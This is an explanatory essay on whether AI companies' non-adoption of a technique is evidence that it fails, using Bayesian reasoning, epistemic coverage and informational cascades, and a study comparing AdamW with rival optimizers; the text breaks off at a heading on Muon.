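# Can the non-adoption of an AI technique be read as evidence that it fails?

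## What the argument says and what "works" can mean

People often judge a technique by who uses it. They reason that technique T would be valuable if it worked, and that capable, well-funded people could use it but don't, so it must not work. In artificial intelligence (AI), the potential users are usually the few companies that train the most capable models, and T may be anything from a new design for those models to a method for making them safer. Some sceptics reason similarly about the whole field, arguing that companies would be spending far more if very powerful AI were near.

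The argument is logically valid. Anyone who accepts that capable people would use T if it worked, and that they do not use it, must also accept that T does not work. The dispute is therefore mostly about the first premise, which people seldom state. Non-adoption also means only that outsiders do not see the potential users using T. Those users may have rejected it after trying it, may never have tried it, or may be using it in secret, and only the first of these is a judgement on the technique.

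### The banknote on the pavement

The argument resembles the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that share prices already reflect what investors know. If today's news implied that a share would be worth more next month, traders would buy it today, raising the price until there was no gain left. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, illustrates this with a joke about a finance professor and a student who come across a $100 bill on the ground. When the student stoops to pick it up, the professor says not to bother, because a real bill would not still be there. *If it were a real $20 bill*, a page on the joke's history, traces it to *The Economist* in 1984.

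The efficiency argument, as it can be called, is the general inference that a valuable opportunity cannot be lying unused because someone would have taken it. This is a good guide to whether there are banknotes on the pavement, because passers-by look down and pick them up. If everyone assumed that any banknote worth taking had already been taken, nobody would pick them up.

Malkiel defends a fairly modest version of the hypothesis. He calls a market efficient if investors cannot earn above-average returns without taking above-average risks. Prices in such a market can still be wrong, and he thinks they were badly wrong during the internet bubble of 1999 and early 2000. He denies only that investors can reliably exploit such errors in advance. Applied to technology, this supports "there is no easy profit in T", which is much weaker than "T does not work".

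Even the weaker claim needs a mechanism that technology often lacks. Suppose a share sells for $10 and a trader has good reason to think it worth $12. She can buy it at the low price because others don't know what she knows, and her buying pushes the price towards $12 without her having to persuade anyone. A researcher who is convinced that a neglected training method would improve the largest AI models cannot do the same, since nobody sells shares in a method. She has to persuade a company that owns the necessary computers, or raise the money for a test herself, and if the test succeeds her competitors can copy the result. The economist William Nordhaus has estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation in American non-farm business since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic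 Research. The private reward for an innovation can therefore be far below its total value, though two percent of an enormous gain can still be a fortune, so innovators may still have a motive.

The efficiency argument has more force for claims about AI that bear on a traded price. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of AI transforming the economy should raise 30- to 50-year real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, but that these rates are low. Either such AI is unlikely within that period or the market is making a large mistake, and anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet on rates rising. People who believe in a neglected technique can rarely make a similar bet.

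Traders also don't always correct the errors they see. In textbooks, arbitrage, which means profiting from a wrong price by trading against it, needs no capital and carries no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, point out that nearly all real arbitrage needs capital and is usually risky, and that a small number of specialists do it with other people's money. In their model, arbitrage can become ineffective when prices are furthest from underlying values. If well-informed professionals can fail to correct errors in a market built for trading, we should expect errors to last longer where the only way to correct them is an expensive engineering project.

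### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, names these differences in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). A price is efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict which way it will move on average. A market is inexploitable if a person cannot make money from any errors it may contain. Adequacy concerns what a whole system of people achieves with its resources. For example, a medical system is adequate at a given price if it uses every known treatment that would save lives at that price.

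A housing market can be inexploitable without being efficient. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 buyers, all sure that prices can only rise, compete for 10,000 houses. Investors who foresee a fall cannot bet against an individual house, so the houses stay overpriced and the investors cannot profit from their better judgement. By contrast, a house on sale for much less than its worth would sell within days, because any one investor could buy it and keep the gain.

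In AI, the counterpart of the underpriced house is a technique that one company could adopt alone, in its own product, and keep the benefit of. Neglect of such a technique is a reason to suspect that it fails. But the comparison is imperfect, because buyers can see a house's asking price and inspect its rooms, whereas a company may learn what a technique is worth only after paying for a large test.

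For adequacy the book has a domestic example. The standard treatment for seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter, is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. It did not help Yudkowsky's wife. He searched for reports of anyone treating such cases with far more light, found none, and decided that the silence was weak evidence, since he could not see who would have gained by running the trial. He hung more than a hundred bulbs around their apartment, and reports that the extra light seems to have mostly cured her. This is one patient and no control group, so it says little about the treatment in general. The same project also produced a small win for the efficiency argument. Yudkowsky had first ordered the cheapest bulbs he could find from Hong Kong, on the theory that the American price might not reflect better quality. They arrived dim and poorly coloured, and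 he bought the expensive ones. (The book's more famous example, in which Yudkowsky judges Japanese monetary policy better than the Bank of Japan did, is in dispute: *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that a mistake there undermines a key point of the book.)

Yudkowsky's model is meant to explain how a whole profession could leave a useful technique untried. Researchers want citations, funders want prestige, and a project needs both a researcher and a funder. If a useful project promises neither citations nor prestige, a public-spirited researcher cannot find the money for it and a public-spirited funder cannot find a researcher. The project does not happen, even though everyone in the system is competing hard. He also warns that such a story is easy to invent about almost anything, and that finding one foolish feature of an institution does not show that it has missed something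 valuable. Both points apply to anyone with a favourite neglected technique.

Some researchers are much closer to the professor's view and hold that most solvable research problems already have solutions. Their best evidence is how quickly a field picks up an obvious opportunity. In 2018 Google released BERT, a program that had learned from large amounts of text to fill in missing words, and by the middle of 2019 other researchers had tried it on nearly every standard language task it plainly applied to. On this view, an outsider with an obvious idea should assume there is a catch if the tools for it have existed for three years or more. An idea looks more promising when the tools are a few months old, or when it takes a combination of skills that few people have.

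Critics reply that many problems stay unsolved because nobody is rewarded for solving them, and some because nobody notices that an existing method would work. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of estimating quantities by guided random sampling, in the early 1950s. Bayesian statisticians adopted it only around 1990, although it suits their calculations extremely well. For nearly four decades they did not use a method that worked in their field, and they had not evaluated and rejected it.

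The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A field can be quick to do whatever earns its members money or standing and slow to do everything else. A trick that makes a commercial AI model cheaper to run should be adopted quickly, as BERT was, provided that the company's engineers know about it. The efficiency argument gets weaker as less of the benefit goes to the person who would have to do the work.

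### Three senses of "works"

"It does not work" can mean at least three things, and non-adoption is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others. Medicine has had separate words for them for decades. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) describes the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane's scheme. Efficacy is whether a treatment does more good than harm under ideal conditions, effectiveness is whether it does so in ordinary practice, and efficiency is whether the effect justifies the resources. (Cochrane's "efficiency" is unrelated to efficient markets.) Haynes writes that almost all clinical trials measure efficacy, typically with carefully chosen patients who are likely to follow the treatment.

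For technology, the three senses are that a technique can work at all, that it works with today's hardware, data and models, and that it is worthwhile for a particular user. Rooftop solar panels, for example, can work at all because sunlight on a panel produces current. Whether they work with today's equipment in a particular northern town depends on the panels now on sale and the local weather. An owner who plans to stay for twenty years may save more than the panels cost, while a tenant who will move out next summer and leave them behind will not. The lack of panels on a street of rented houses is therefore almost no evidence about whether panels generate electricity, because short tenancies can explain it.

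The three senses are roughly nested. A technique that pays for a user generally works with today's equipment, though a firm can profit from a useless technique if its customers believe in it. A technique that works with today's equipment can work at all. Neither implication holds in reverse. A person deciding whether to adopt a technique is deciding whether it pays, so non-adoption bears most directly on that sense. It bears less on whether the technique works with present equipment, and least on whether it can work at all, because a technique that is possible can still fail to pay for many reasons.

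The same gap appears in finance. Share prices show some momentum: a rise is followed by another rise slightly more often than chance. Malkiel accepts the statistical evidence for this but still advises against trading on it, because the effect is so small that the cost of buying and selling uses up the gain. An investor can therefore sensibly ignore momentum, but an observer would be wrong to conclude from this that momentum does not exist.

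### The AI terms

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. It can then write, answer questions or produce code. It acquires most of its abilities in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the data. Developers usually then do fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs.

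Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It requires specialised chips, data centres and electricity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the compute used in machine-learning training runs has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. California's law on such companies, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using compute above a high threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

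Many current models write out intermediate reasoning as text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An alternative is neuralese, long reasoning inside a model's internal states that never passes through readable text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites the fact that developers have not switched to neuralese as evidence that the switch is hard.

### Four links between working and being seen in use

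A technique that can work comes into visible use only if four further things are true.

Someone has to test the technique properly, which in AI may mean a large training run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a developer's compute as split between serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Compute used for one is unavailable to the others, so even a promising idea has to compete for the resources to be tested.

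The technique's complements have to exist. A complement is something a technique needs in order to succeed, such as suitable chips, a larger model or another method that nobody has invented yet. Without its complements, a technique can fail a careful test that it would pass some years later, once they exist.

The person who could adopt the technique also has to gain enough from it to justify switching and the risk of being wrong. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that frontier developers will not risk a fundamentally new approach while larger versions of the current one keep improving. If so, they would pass over some approaches that work, and would be reasonable to do so.

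Finally, the argument depends on outsiders being able to tell whether a technique is in use. Developers differ in how much they disclose about their training data and model design. Customers can notice a technique that visibly changes what a product does, but they may not notice a change in how the model was trained, and the developer may prefer to keep that change from competitors. A technique can therefore be in daily use while outsiders wrongly believe that nobody uses it.

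## How far non-use should lower the probability that a technique works

Suppose someone gives a technique a 30 percent chance of working, then learns that no frontier developer appears to use it. How far her estimate should fall depends on the probability *a* that outsiders would see the technique in use if it works, and the probability *b* that they would see it in use if it fails. Usually *b* is small but not zero, because people sometimes adopt useless methods, as they have with surgical fads in medicine.

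### The likelihood ratio

If the technique works, the chance of seeing no use is 1 − *a*. If it fails, the chance is 1 − *b*. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable non-use is if the technique fails than if it works:

likelihood ratio = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) gives it in this form, where the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the prior probability that a technique works is 30 percent, the odds that it fails are 7 to 3. Suppose the chance of use is 90 percent for a technique that works (*a*) and 5 percent for one that fails (*b*). Non-use then has a probability of 0.95 if the technique fails and 0.10 if it works, so the likelihood ratio is 9.5. The odds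 of failure become 66.5 to 3, and the probability that the technique works drops to about 4 percent.

The same observation lowers the probability that the technique works much less when *a* is lower. In this table the prior is always 30 percent and *b* is always 5 percent.

| Chance of visible use if the technique works (*a*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works, after seeing no use |
|---|---|---|
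| 90% | 9.5 | 4% |
| 75% | 3.8 | 10% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 29% |

If someone treats "they would be using it if it worked" as settling the matter, they are therefore claiming that *a* is around 90 percent or more. If *a* is 10 percent, non-use should barely change anyone's mind.

The exact value of *b* matters little while it stays small. With *a* at 30 percent, lowering *b* from 5 percent to zero moves the posterior only from 24 to 23 percent. It matters more for fashionable techniques. Suppose companies would advertise an impressive-sounding method even if it did nothing, but would be more inclined to keep quiet if they found it worked. If *b* is then 40 percent and *a* 30 percent, the ratio is below 1, and non-use slightly raises the probability that the method works, from 30 to 33 percent. Such cases are probably rare.

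The result also depends on the prior, which might come from how often published methods of the same kind hold up, or from a good experiment on a small model. Two people with different priors can agree about what non-use shows and still disagree about whether the technique works. If both accept that *a* is 90 percent, a person who starts at 80 percent should end at about 30 percent, while the person who started at 30 percent should end at about 4 percent.

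### Absence of evidence

If finding a technique in use would raise the probability that it works, not finding it in use must lower that probability. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people sometimes use to reject the whole inference, is therefore wrong as a general rule. Suppose *a* is 30 percent, *b* is 5 percent and the prior is 30 percent. The chance of finding the technique in use is then 12.5 percent, made up of 9 percent from cases where it works and people use it, and 3.5 percent from cases where it fails and people use it anyway. Finding it in use would raise the probability that it works to 72 percent, and not finding it in use would lower the probability to 24 percent. The average of 72 and 24, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the prior of 30 percent.

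The possible rise and fall in the estimate, each weighted by its probability, must balance. Otherwise a person could expect in advance to become more confident, and should then be more confident already. So if visible use would be evidence that a technique works, non-use must be at least some evidence that it doesn't. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right only in that the two can differ greatly in strength. Here, use would raise the estimate by 42 percentage points, while non-use lowers it by 6.

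The slogan is strictly true only when the likelihood ratio is 1. Young and colleagues use Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would see no teapot whether or not it was there, so seeing none is not evidence either way. Their contrasting example is someone who accuses a partner of having an affair and gets no answer. A faithful partner would probably have denied it, so the silence is some evidence of an affair. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's more famous use of the slogan. When critics of the Iraq war pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction, he replied that this was not evidence that there were none. Pedersen and Kallestrup think he was not entitled to this reply. Whether he was depends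 on how likely the searches were to find weapons if they existed.

### Four likely steps can make a weak inference

For a technique that can work at all, *a* is roughly the product of the four links:

*a* = P(someone tests it properly) × P(its complements exist) × P(the adopter gains) × P(outsiders can tell)

Each probability assumes that the technique works and that the earlier links in the row have held. (The formula leaves out companies that adopt a working technique on a hunch, without a proper test, which would raise *a* a little.)

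Suppose each link has a probability of 80 percent. Each is likely on its own, but the probability that all of them hold is only 41 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, and non-use lowers a 30 percent prior to 21 percent. That drop is meaningful but far too small to justify dismissing the technique.

To bring the probability that the technique works below 10 percent, *a* has to be above about 75 percent, which takes four links of about 93 percent each. One weak link is enough to make non-use weak evidence, because *a* can never be higher than its weakest link. If there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone has tested the technique properly, non-use lowers the probability only from 30 to about 26 or 27 percent, even if the other three links are certain.

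Treating the links as independent can understate the chance that all four hold. For example, half of all working techniques might have an enthusiastic team behind them at a large company, making all four links certain, while for the other half each link has a probability of 60 percent. Each link would still average 80 percent across all the techniques, but the chance that all four hold would be 56 percent, not 41, because the links tend to succeed or fail together. The posterior probability that an unused technique works would then be 16 percent instead of 21. A sceptic can fairly make this point against anyone who lists many obstacles and multiplies the probabilities of clearing each one. A company that has paid for a large test, for instance, probably expected to gain from a good result, so the third link should be more likely once the first has held.

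The result also depends on which sense of "works" is in dispute. If the claim is that the technique works with today's hardware, data and models, then its complements exist by definition, and only three links can fail. If the claim is that it would pay for the company in question, only testing and visibility can. With 80 percent for each remaining link and the same 30 percent prior, non-use lowers the probability to 18 percent for the second sense and 14 percent for the third, against 21 percent for the claim that the technique can work at all. (In practice the priors should differ too, since fewer techniques pay than are possible.)

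### How long to wait

Even a good technique takes time to spread, so *a* increases with time. In the simplest model, every working technique has the same chance of being adopted in each year it remains unused. If adoption takes *d* years on average, the chance that a working technique is still unused after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*d*).

With an average delay of five years, a working technique has a 67 percent chance of still being unused after two years, and a 5 percent chance after fifteen. If *b* stays at 5 percent, a 30 percent prior falls to 23 percent after two years of non-use and to 2 percent after fifteen. The years of non-use should be counted from when people could first have adopted the technique, which may be much later than when it was first described.

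This calculation assumes that every working technique eventually comes into visible use. If only 41 percent do, as with four links of 80 percent each, the probability that an unused technique works is 28 percent after two years and 22 percent after fifteen, and it never falls below 21 percent. Waiting longer helps rule out that users were merely slow, but not that they had no reason to adopt the technique or that they adopted it in secret.

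The average delay can also be longer than five years. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) cites interviews by the sociologists Ryan and Gross with farmers in Iowa about hybrid corn, which spread there between 1928 and 1941. Farmers planted the new seed an average of nine years after first hearing of it. With nine years in the formula, the chance of continued non-use after fifteen years is 19 percent instead of 5, and the probability that the technique works is 8 percent instead of 2.

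The farmers' nine-year delay shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because it is an average for individual farmers, and "nobody uses it" becomes false as soon as one person does. If ten farmers decided independently, each with an average delay of nine years, the first would on average plant the seed in less than one year. Complete non-use by many people is therefore stronger evidence that a technique fails than their individual slowness would suggest, provided they decide independently.

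A bigger problem is that nobody knows in advance how long working techniques take, on average, to be adopted. Suppose the average is equally likely to be five years or fifty. A working technique then has about a 40 percent chance of going fifteen years without visible use, and after such a wait the probability that the technique works is 15 percent. If the average were known to be five years, that probability would be 2 percent. Bayesian statisticians did not take up Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, for nearly four decades. Someone sure of a five-year average would have given a working technique less than a one in a thousand chance of waiting that long.

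Some growers also had a good reason not to use hybrid corn. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a village in New Mexico with 84 growers, where the new seed yielded three times as much as the old. None of the growers used it in 1945, and 60 percent did by 1947, but by 1949 only 3 percent did, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. An observer in 1949 could have correctly inferred that the seed was a bad choice for people who were going to eat the corn, but not that it failed to raise yields. Because these growers had tried the seed, their rejection was much better evidence than the hesitation of farmers in Iowa who had only heard of it.

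### "If that were true, I would have heard"

Philosophers have studied the same inference in everyday life. A football fan who has seen no news of her team selling its star player concludes that the team hasn't sold him. Such reasoning is safe when the person would have heard the news if it were true, a condition Sanford Goldberg calls "epistemic coverage" in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

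Pedersen and Kallestrup set out Goldberg's five conditions. The hearer must rely on a source, the source must reliably cover matters of this kind, it must have had enough time to find out and report, it must have reported nothing, and the hearer must be someone a report would have reached. The football fan easily meets all five if she follows the sports news, since reporters compete to report transfers first.

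The conditions match the links fairly well if we treat a developer's visible adoption of a technique as the report. A source exists if somebody tests the technique. Its coverage is reliable if two things hold. The test would succeed if the technique works, which requires the complements, and the company would act on a success, which requires that the company gain from doing so. Enough time has passed if the usual adoption delay is over. The silence is the non-adoption. The last condition is that outsiders could see adoption if it happened.

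A company's non-adoption of an AI technique is harder to interpret than a newspaper's silence about a transfer, because newspapers are in the business of reporting transfers, while companies don't adopt techniques to inform anyone. A company may know that a method works and still not use it because switching would cost more than it brings in. To an outsider, this looks the same as not using a method because it fails.

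Pedersen and Kallestrup refine the account by merging the first three conditions into one, the epistemic coverage condition. They also replace Goldberg's source that investigates and reports with one that "tracks" whether something is so and makes the evidence available, because a person can rely in the same way on her eyesight, which doesn't involve reporting. In AI, a public test on which anyone can compare models could play this role without anyone deciding to announce anything.

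Pedersen and Kallestrup then describe an ideal case in which, for a high proportion of the claims in some area, a person has evidence for a claim from her source if and only if the claim is true. They show that in this case, lacking evidence good enough to justify believing a claim is enough to justify disbelieving it. In the terms used above, *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0. With *a* at 95 percent and *b* at 5 percent, the ratio is 19, and a 30 percent prior falls to 2 percent. *b* does not reach zero because even a good source will sometimes report something false. They mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was still alive.

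They also endorse a requirement that the philosopher Axel Gelfert calls epistemic penetration, which is that the evidence must spread beyond whoever first obtained it. A national newspaper may depend on a news agency, which depends on a reporter on the spot, and a failure anywhere along the chain means that readers hear nothing. The chain can be just as fragile for a technique inside a private company. The researcher who ran the successful experiment knows about it, and her colleagues may know, but her employer decides whether to tell anyone else and would rather not help competitors.

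The hardest part in practice is knowing whether one would have heard if something were true. A writer in the Illinois Times recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty worldwide had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend denied it because he thought he would have heard. The fall was real, but it had received little news coverage.

*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) defends relying on coverage for the broad outlines of science that matters to public policy, but not for details or obscure subjects. If there were a good objection to the main findings of climate science, experts would have dealt with it, and any large change in their opinion would have reached the public. But if a video claims that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, rather than between 2.5 and 4, a viewer can't dismiss the claim by reasoning that he would have heard about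 it, since no newspaper would have reported so small a change. The same goes for the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Most techniques for training AI models are more like the date of that eruption than the main findings of climate science. A member of the public has essentially no coverage of them, though an engineer at a frontier developer may have a good deal.

Levy also notes that people can believe they have coverage when they don't, and that the two situations may feel the same to them. They can sincerely say that experts would have dealt with an objection by now, whether they are dismissing a bad objection to good science or a good objection to bad science. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats coverage as a special case of the philosopher Douglas Walton's account of when an argument may close, and notes that it allows closure after very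 little exchange between the two sides. People can then dismiss a surprising claim without discussing it, which saves a lot of time when coverage is good but can leave a mistake undiscovered when coverage is bad.

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* makes a different criticism, that some arguments from ignorance are sound even without coverage, when a claim could be true without having become known. Rules about the burden of proof seem a natural example. A company may reasonably refuse to spend a large sum on a technique until someone has shown that it works, but its refusal doesn't indicate how probable it is that the technique works.

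It also matters whether the silent party had a reason to speak. To test how people take this into account, Young and colleagues gave 325 British participants eight short dialogues in which a politician ignores a question about a government tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reform had improved the nation's wealth, where a "yes" would have suited the politician, or whether it had worsened the nation's debt, where a "yes" would have embarrassed him. When the politician ignored a question he would have liked to answer with "yes", participants took the answer to be "no". They were more confident of this when he was in a position to know and when lying was risky. A second group of 49 people estimated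 the politician's knowledge and motives, and applying Bayes' rule to their estimates accounted for 98 percent of the variation between the eight average answers.

The experiment shows how people reason. They could still be wrong about a particular company, but their reasoning is sensible. If a developer advertises every improvement that customers might pay for, its silence about a technique that would be a selling point is informative. But we should expect silence either way if the developer would rather hide the technique from competitors.

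### Why many non-users may count as few

So far the argument has treated non-use as a single observation, but people who use the efficiency argument often add that *everyone* has passed the technique over, which sounds much stronger. Suppose that ten companies each evaluate a method and reject it, and that each company's judgement is right 70 percent of the time. One rejection is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times more probable if the method fails than if it works. If the judgements are independent, all ten rejections are about 4,800 times more probable if it fails. A 30 percent prior probability that the method works would then fall to less than one in ten thousand.

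The ten companies may, however, have watched each other. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to work or to fail. Each person gets one private hint, which is right with the same probability for everyone. They also see what all the earlier people chose, but not their hints.

Suppose each hint is right 70 percent of the time. The first person follows her hint, so the second can infer it from her choice. He makes the same choice if his own hint agrees and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If both reject the method, the third person knows that the first hint was unfavourable and that the second probably was too. Even a favourable hint of her own cannot outweigh this, so she rejects the method whatever her hint. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from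 her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him. This is an informational cascade, a run of people copying earlier choices instead of using their own information. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third follows her own hint, as the first person did.

The chance of a wrong outcome can be calculated from the first two choices. If the method works, the first person rejects it with probability 0.3. If the first person rejects it, the second does too with probability 0.65, which is 0.3 for a bad hint plus half of 0.7 for a good hint followed by a coin toss that favors rejection. Both reject it with probability 0.195, and by the same reasoning both adopt it with probability 0.595. In the remaining 21 percent of cases they split and the process starts again. A working method therefore ends in mass rejection with probability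 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. A method that fails ends in mass rejection about 75 percent of the time.

So mass rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 3, however many people take part, and lowers a 30 percent prior to 12 percent. A single independent rejection would have lowered it to 16 percent, so a thousand rejections can be only slightly better evidence than the first one alone. This happens in the model even though nobody is foolish or conformist. Each person makes the best choice available to her, but that choice hides her own information from everyone who comes later.

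There is some evidence that people behave like this when the stakes are high. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research that followed, cites a study of patients waiting for a transplant, who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. It also cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

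The ratio of 3 depends on how people act when their evidence is balanced and on how accurate their hints are. In a later version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a person with balanced evidence follows her own hint instead of tossing a coin, so the second choice always reveals the second hint. About 16 percent of working methods then end in mass rejection, the ratio is 5.4, and the posterior is 7 percent. Under this assumption, mass rejection is exactly as strong as evidence from two independent rejections. More accurate hints also make mass rejection of working methods less common. At 90 percent accuracy and with coin tosses, only 6 percent of working methods are rejected.

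The model makes other assumptions that matter more. Everyone has the same costs and gains, chooses between yes and no, and never sees how earlier adopters fared. If people could see each other's hints as well as their choices, they would eventually reach the right answer almost every time. A field's verdict is therefore much more trustworthy when test results are openly published than when people can see only who uses what.

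A wider range of choices can also help, since a company that runs a small pilot reveals more than one that can only adopt fully or not at all. But adding options doesn't always help. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when hints are 70 percent accurate, adding a middle option to the original two leads the first person to choose it whatever her hint, and everyone copies her. With five options the typical error falls sharply, and with very many it nearly disappears.

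Smith and Sørensen proved that people in such a sequence eventually learn the truth if and only if there is no limit to how strong a private hint can be. Someone with an overwhelming test result ignores the crowd, and her choice then informs everyone else. This suggests that non-use is better evidence against large claims than against modest ones. If a technique cut the cost of training by nine tenths even in small experiments, many people would get hints too strong to ignore. If it saved 5 percent, and only in large models, a wrong cascade could last a long time.

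Seeing results often helps too, but it helps least when a cascade has settled on rejection, because nobody learns how a technique performs if nobody uses it. The survey describes a choice between two options, one that can earn 1 and another that can earn 2. If early information favours the first and it performs well, everyone may stay with it and never try the better one.

Outsiders looking at AI also see who has adopted a technique but not who has rejected it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this to car sales, where anyone can find out how many Teslas have been sold but not how many people considered one and decided against it. In one of the models they review, people see only the number of adopters, and a cascade of rejection can start only if they have some idea of how many others have already decided. Someone who knows that a method is ten years old and sees no users will infer that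 many people have rejected it, although perhaps nobody has considered it.

Companies can also wait, which the 1992 model does not allow. When people can choose when to act, each has a reason to let others go first and learn from them. In some models that allow waiting, everyone holds back until the best-informed person acts, and then all the others follow at once. An observer who sees no use during the wait may take it for rejection, although some of those waiting have favourable information.

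Cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. In the original model, with hints that are 75 percent accurate, 81 percent of cascades are correct. That figure rises to 86 percent if, on average, one additional hint becomes public over a thousand decisions, and to 98 percent with ten. A long period of non-use can therefore end suddenly after one published result. People who mistake copied choices for independent ones become more certain as the crowd grows, and in some models they end up fully convinced of something false. An outsider who computes a ratio of 4,800 from ten companies that copied each other makes the same mistake.

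Companies can also pass over a technique for the same reason without copying one another. If it needs a kind of chip that nobody makes, for example, none of them will use it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that something the technique needs is unavailable to everyone. Then the probability of universal non-use is at least 20 percent even if the technique can work, so the likelihood ratio in favor of failure cannot exceed 5, no matter how many companies there are. Non-use therefore cannot lower a 30 percent prior probability that the technique works to less than about 8 percent.

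The basic model's most important assumption for AI is probably that private hints are free. If each person has to pay even a tiny amount for a hint, the second person never buys one, because it could at most cancel out the first person's choice, and copying would still be as good as the alternative. Everyone then follows the first person, and the whole field's rejection is only as much evidence as one person's judgement. A proper test of a new training method can cost far more than a tiny amount. If five developers each ran their own large test and dropped the method, that would be strong evidence against it, but if four of them had only heard that the first dropped it, the five rejections should be counted as one.

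## Whether anyone tested it properly

Outsiders rarely know whether any developer has given a technique a fair, large-scale test. Optimizers, the rules that update a model's parameters (its internal numbers) during training, are a good first case because researchers eventually ran fair tests in public. For years nearly every developer of large language models used an optimizer called AdamW, while researchers published many rivals that they said would train a model 1.4 to 2 times faster. People who inferred from AdamW's dominance that these claims were inflated were largely right.

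### AdamW and its rivals

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (September 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They suspected that many earlier comparisons had been unfair to AdamW. Every optimizer has settings that researchers must choose, such as the learning rate (the size of the step at each update) and the weight decay (how strongly parameters are pulled towards zero). Researchers often tuned these settings for their own method but copied AdamW's from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. On a model with 100 million parameters, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that was no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast.

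The Stanford team trained models of 0.13, 0.3, 0.52 and 1.2 billion parameters. The training text was one, two, four or eight times the standard amount, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For six combinations of model size and amount of text, they tuned all eleven optimizers one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly helped and repeating this until no change did. For six more, they re-tuned only the settings whose best values shift with scale. They then fitted a formula to predict good settings for the largest model, and checked its predictions for AdamW with a full search.

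They measured speed by the text needed to reach a given loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's results:

loss = α*D*^(−*B*) + β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, and α, *B* and β are constants. If a rival reaches some loss after 100 billion tokens, and the curve implies that AdamW would need 130 billion, the rival's speedup is 1.3.

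The fastest rivals were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which treat a layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Their speedup over AdamW peaked at about 1.4 times, in models with 0.1 billion parameters, and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size the faster training no longer produced a more capable model. Across ten standard tests, the AdamW model trained on the most text averaged 67.2 percent and its Muon counterpart 67.0. The speedups are also measured only in tokens, so they leave out the extra calculation that matrix methods need at each step. Good software can keep that overhead below 10 percent, but a figure close to that would cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold speedup.

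The team found other ways to get a misleading result. Optimizers that lead early in training can fall behind by the end, when the learning rate drops, so stopping a comparison halfway may give the wrong winner. Using the same settings for every optimizer is unfair because the best settings differ. The best weight decay is about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. The team behind another rival, Sophia, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best rate look much lower than it normally is.

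Developers were therefore right to ignore the claims of doubled speed. They would have been wrong to think that nothing beat AdamW, since the matrix methods were consistently a little faster. Non-use was good evidence against a large advantage but not against a small one. It is unclear why developers ignored the claims. Some may have run careful private tests, and others may simply have distrusted the papers.

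Even careful tests can disagree when they cover different conditions. Semenov and colleagues ran a comparison at the same time as Wen and colleagues, and found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen's used at least 0.4 million.

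### Muon

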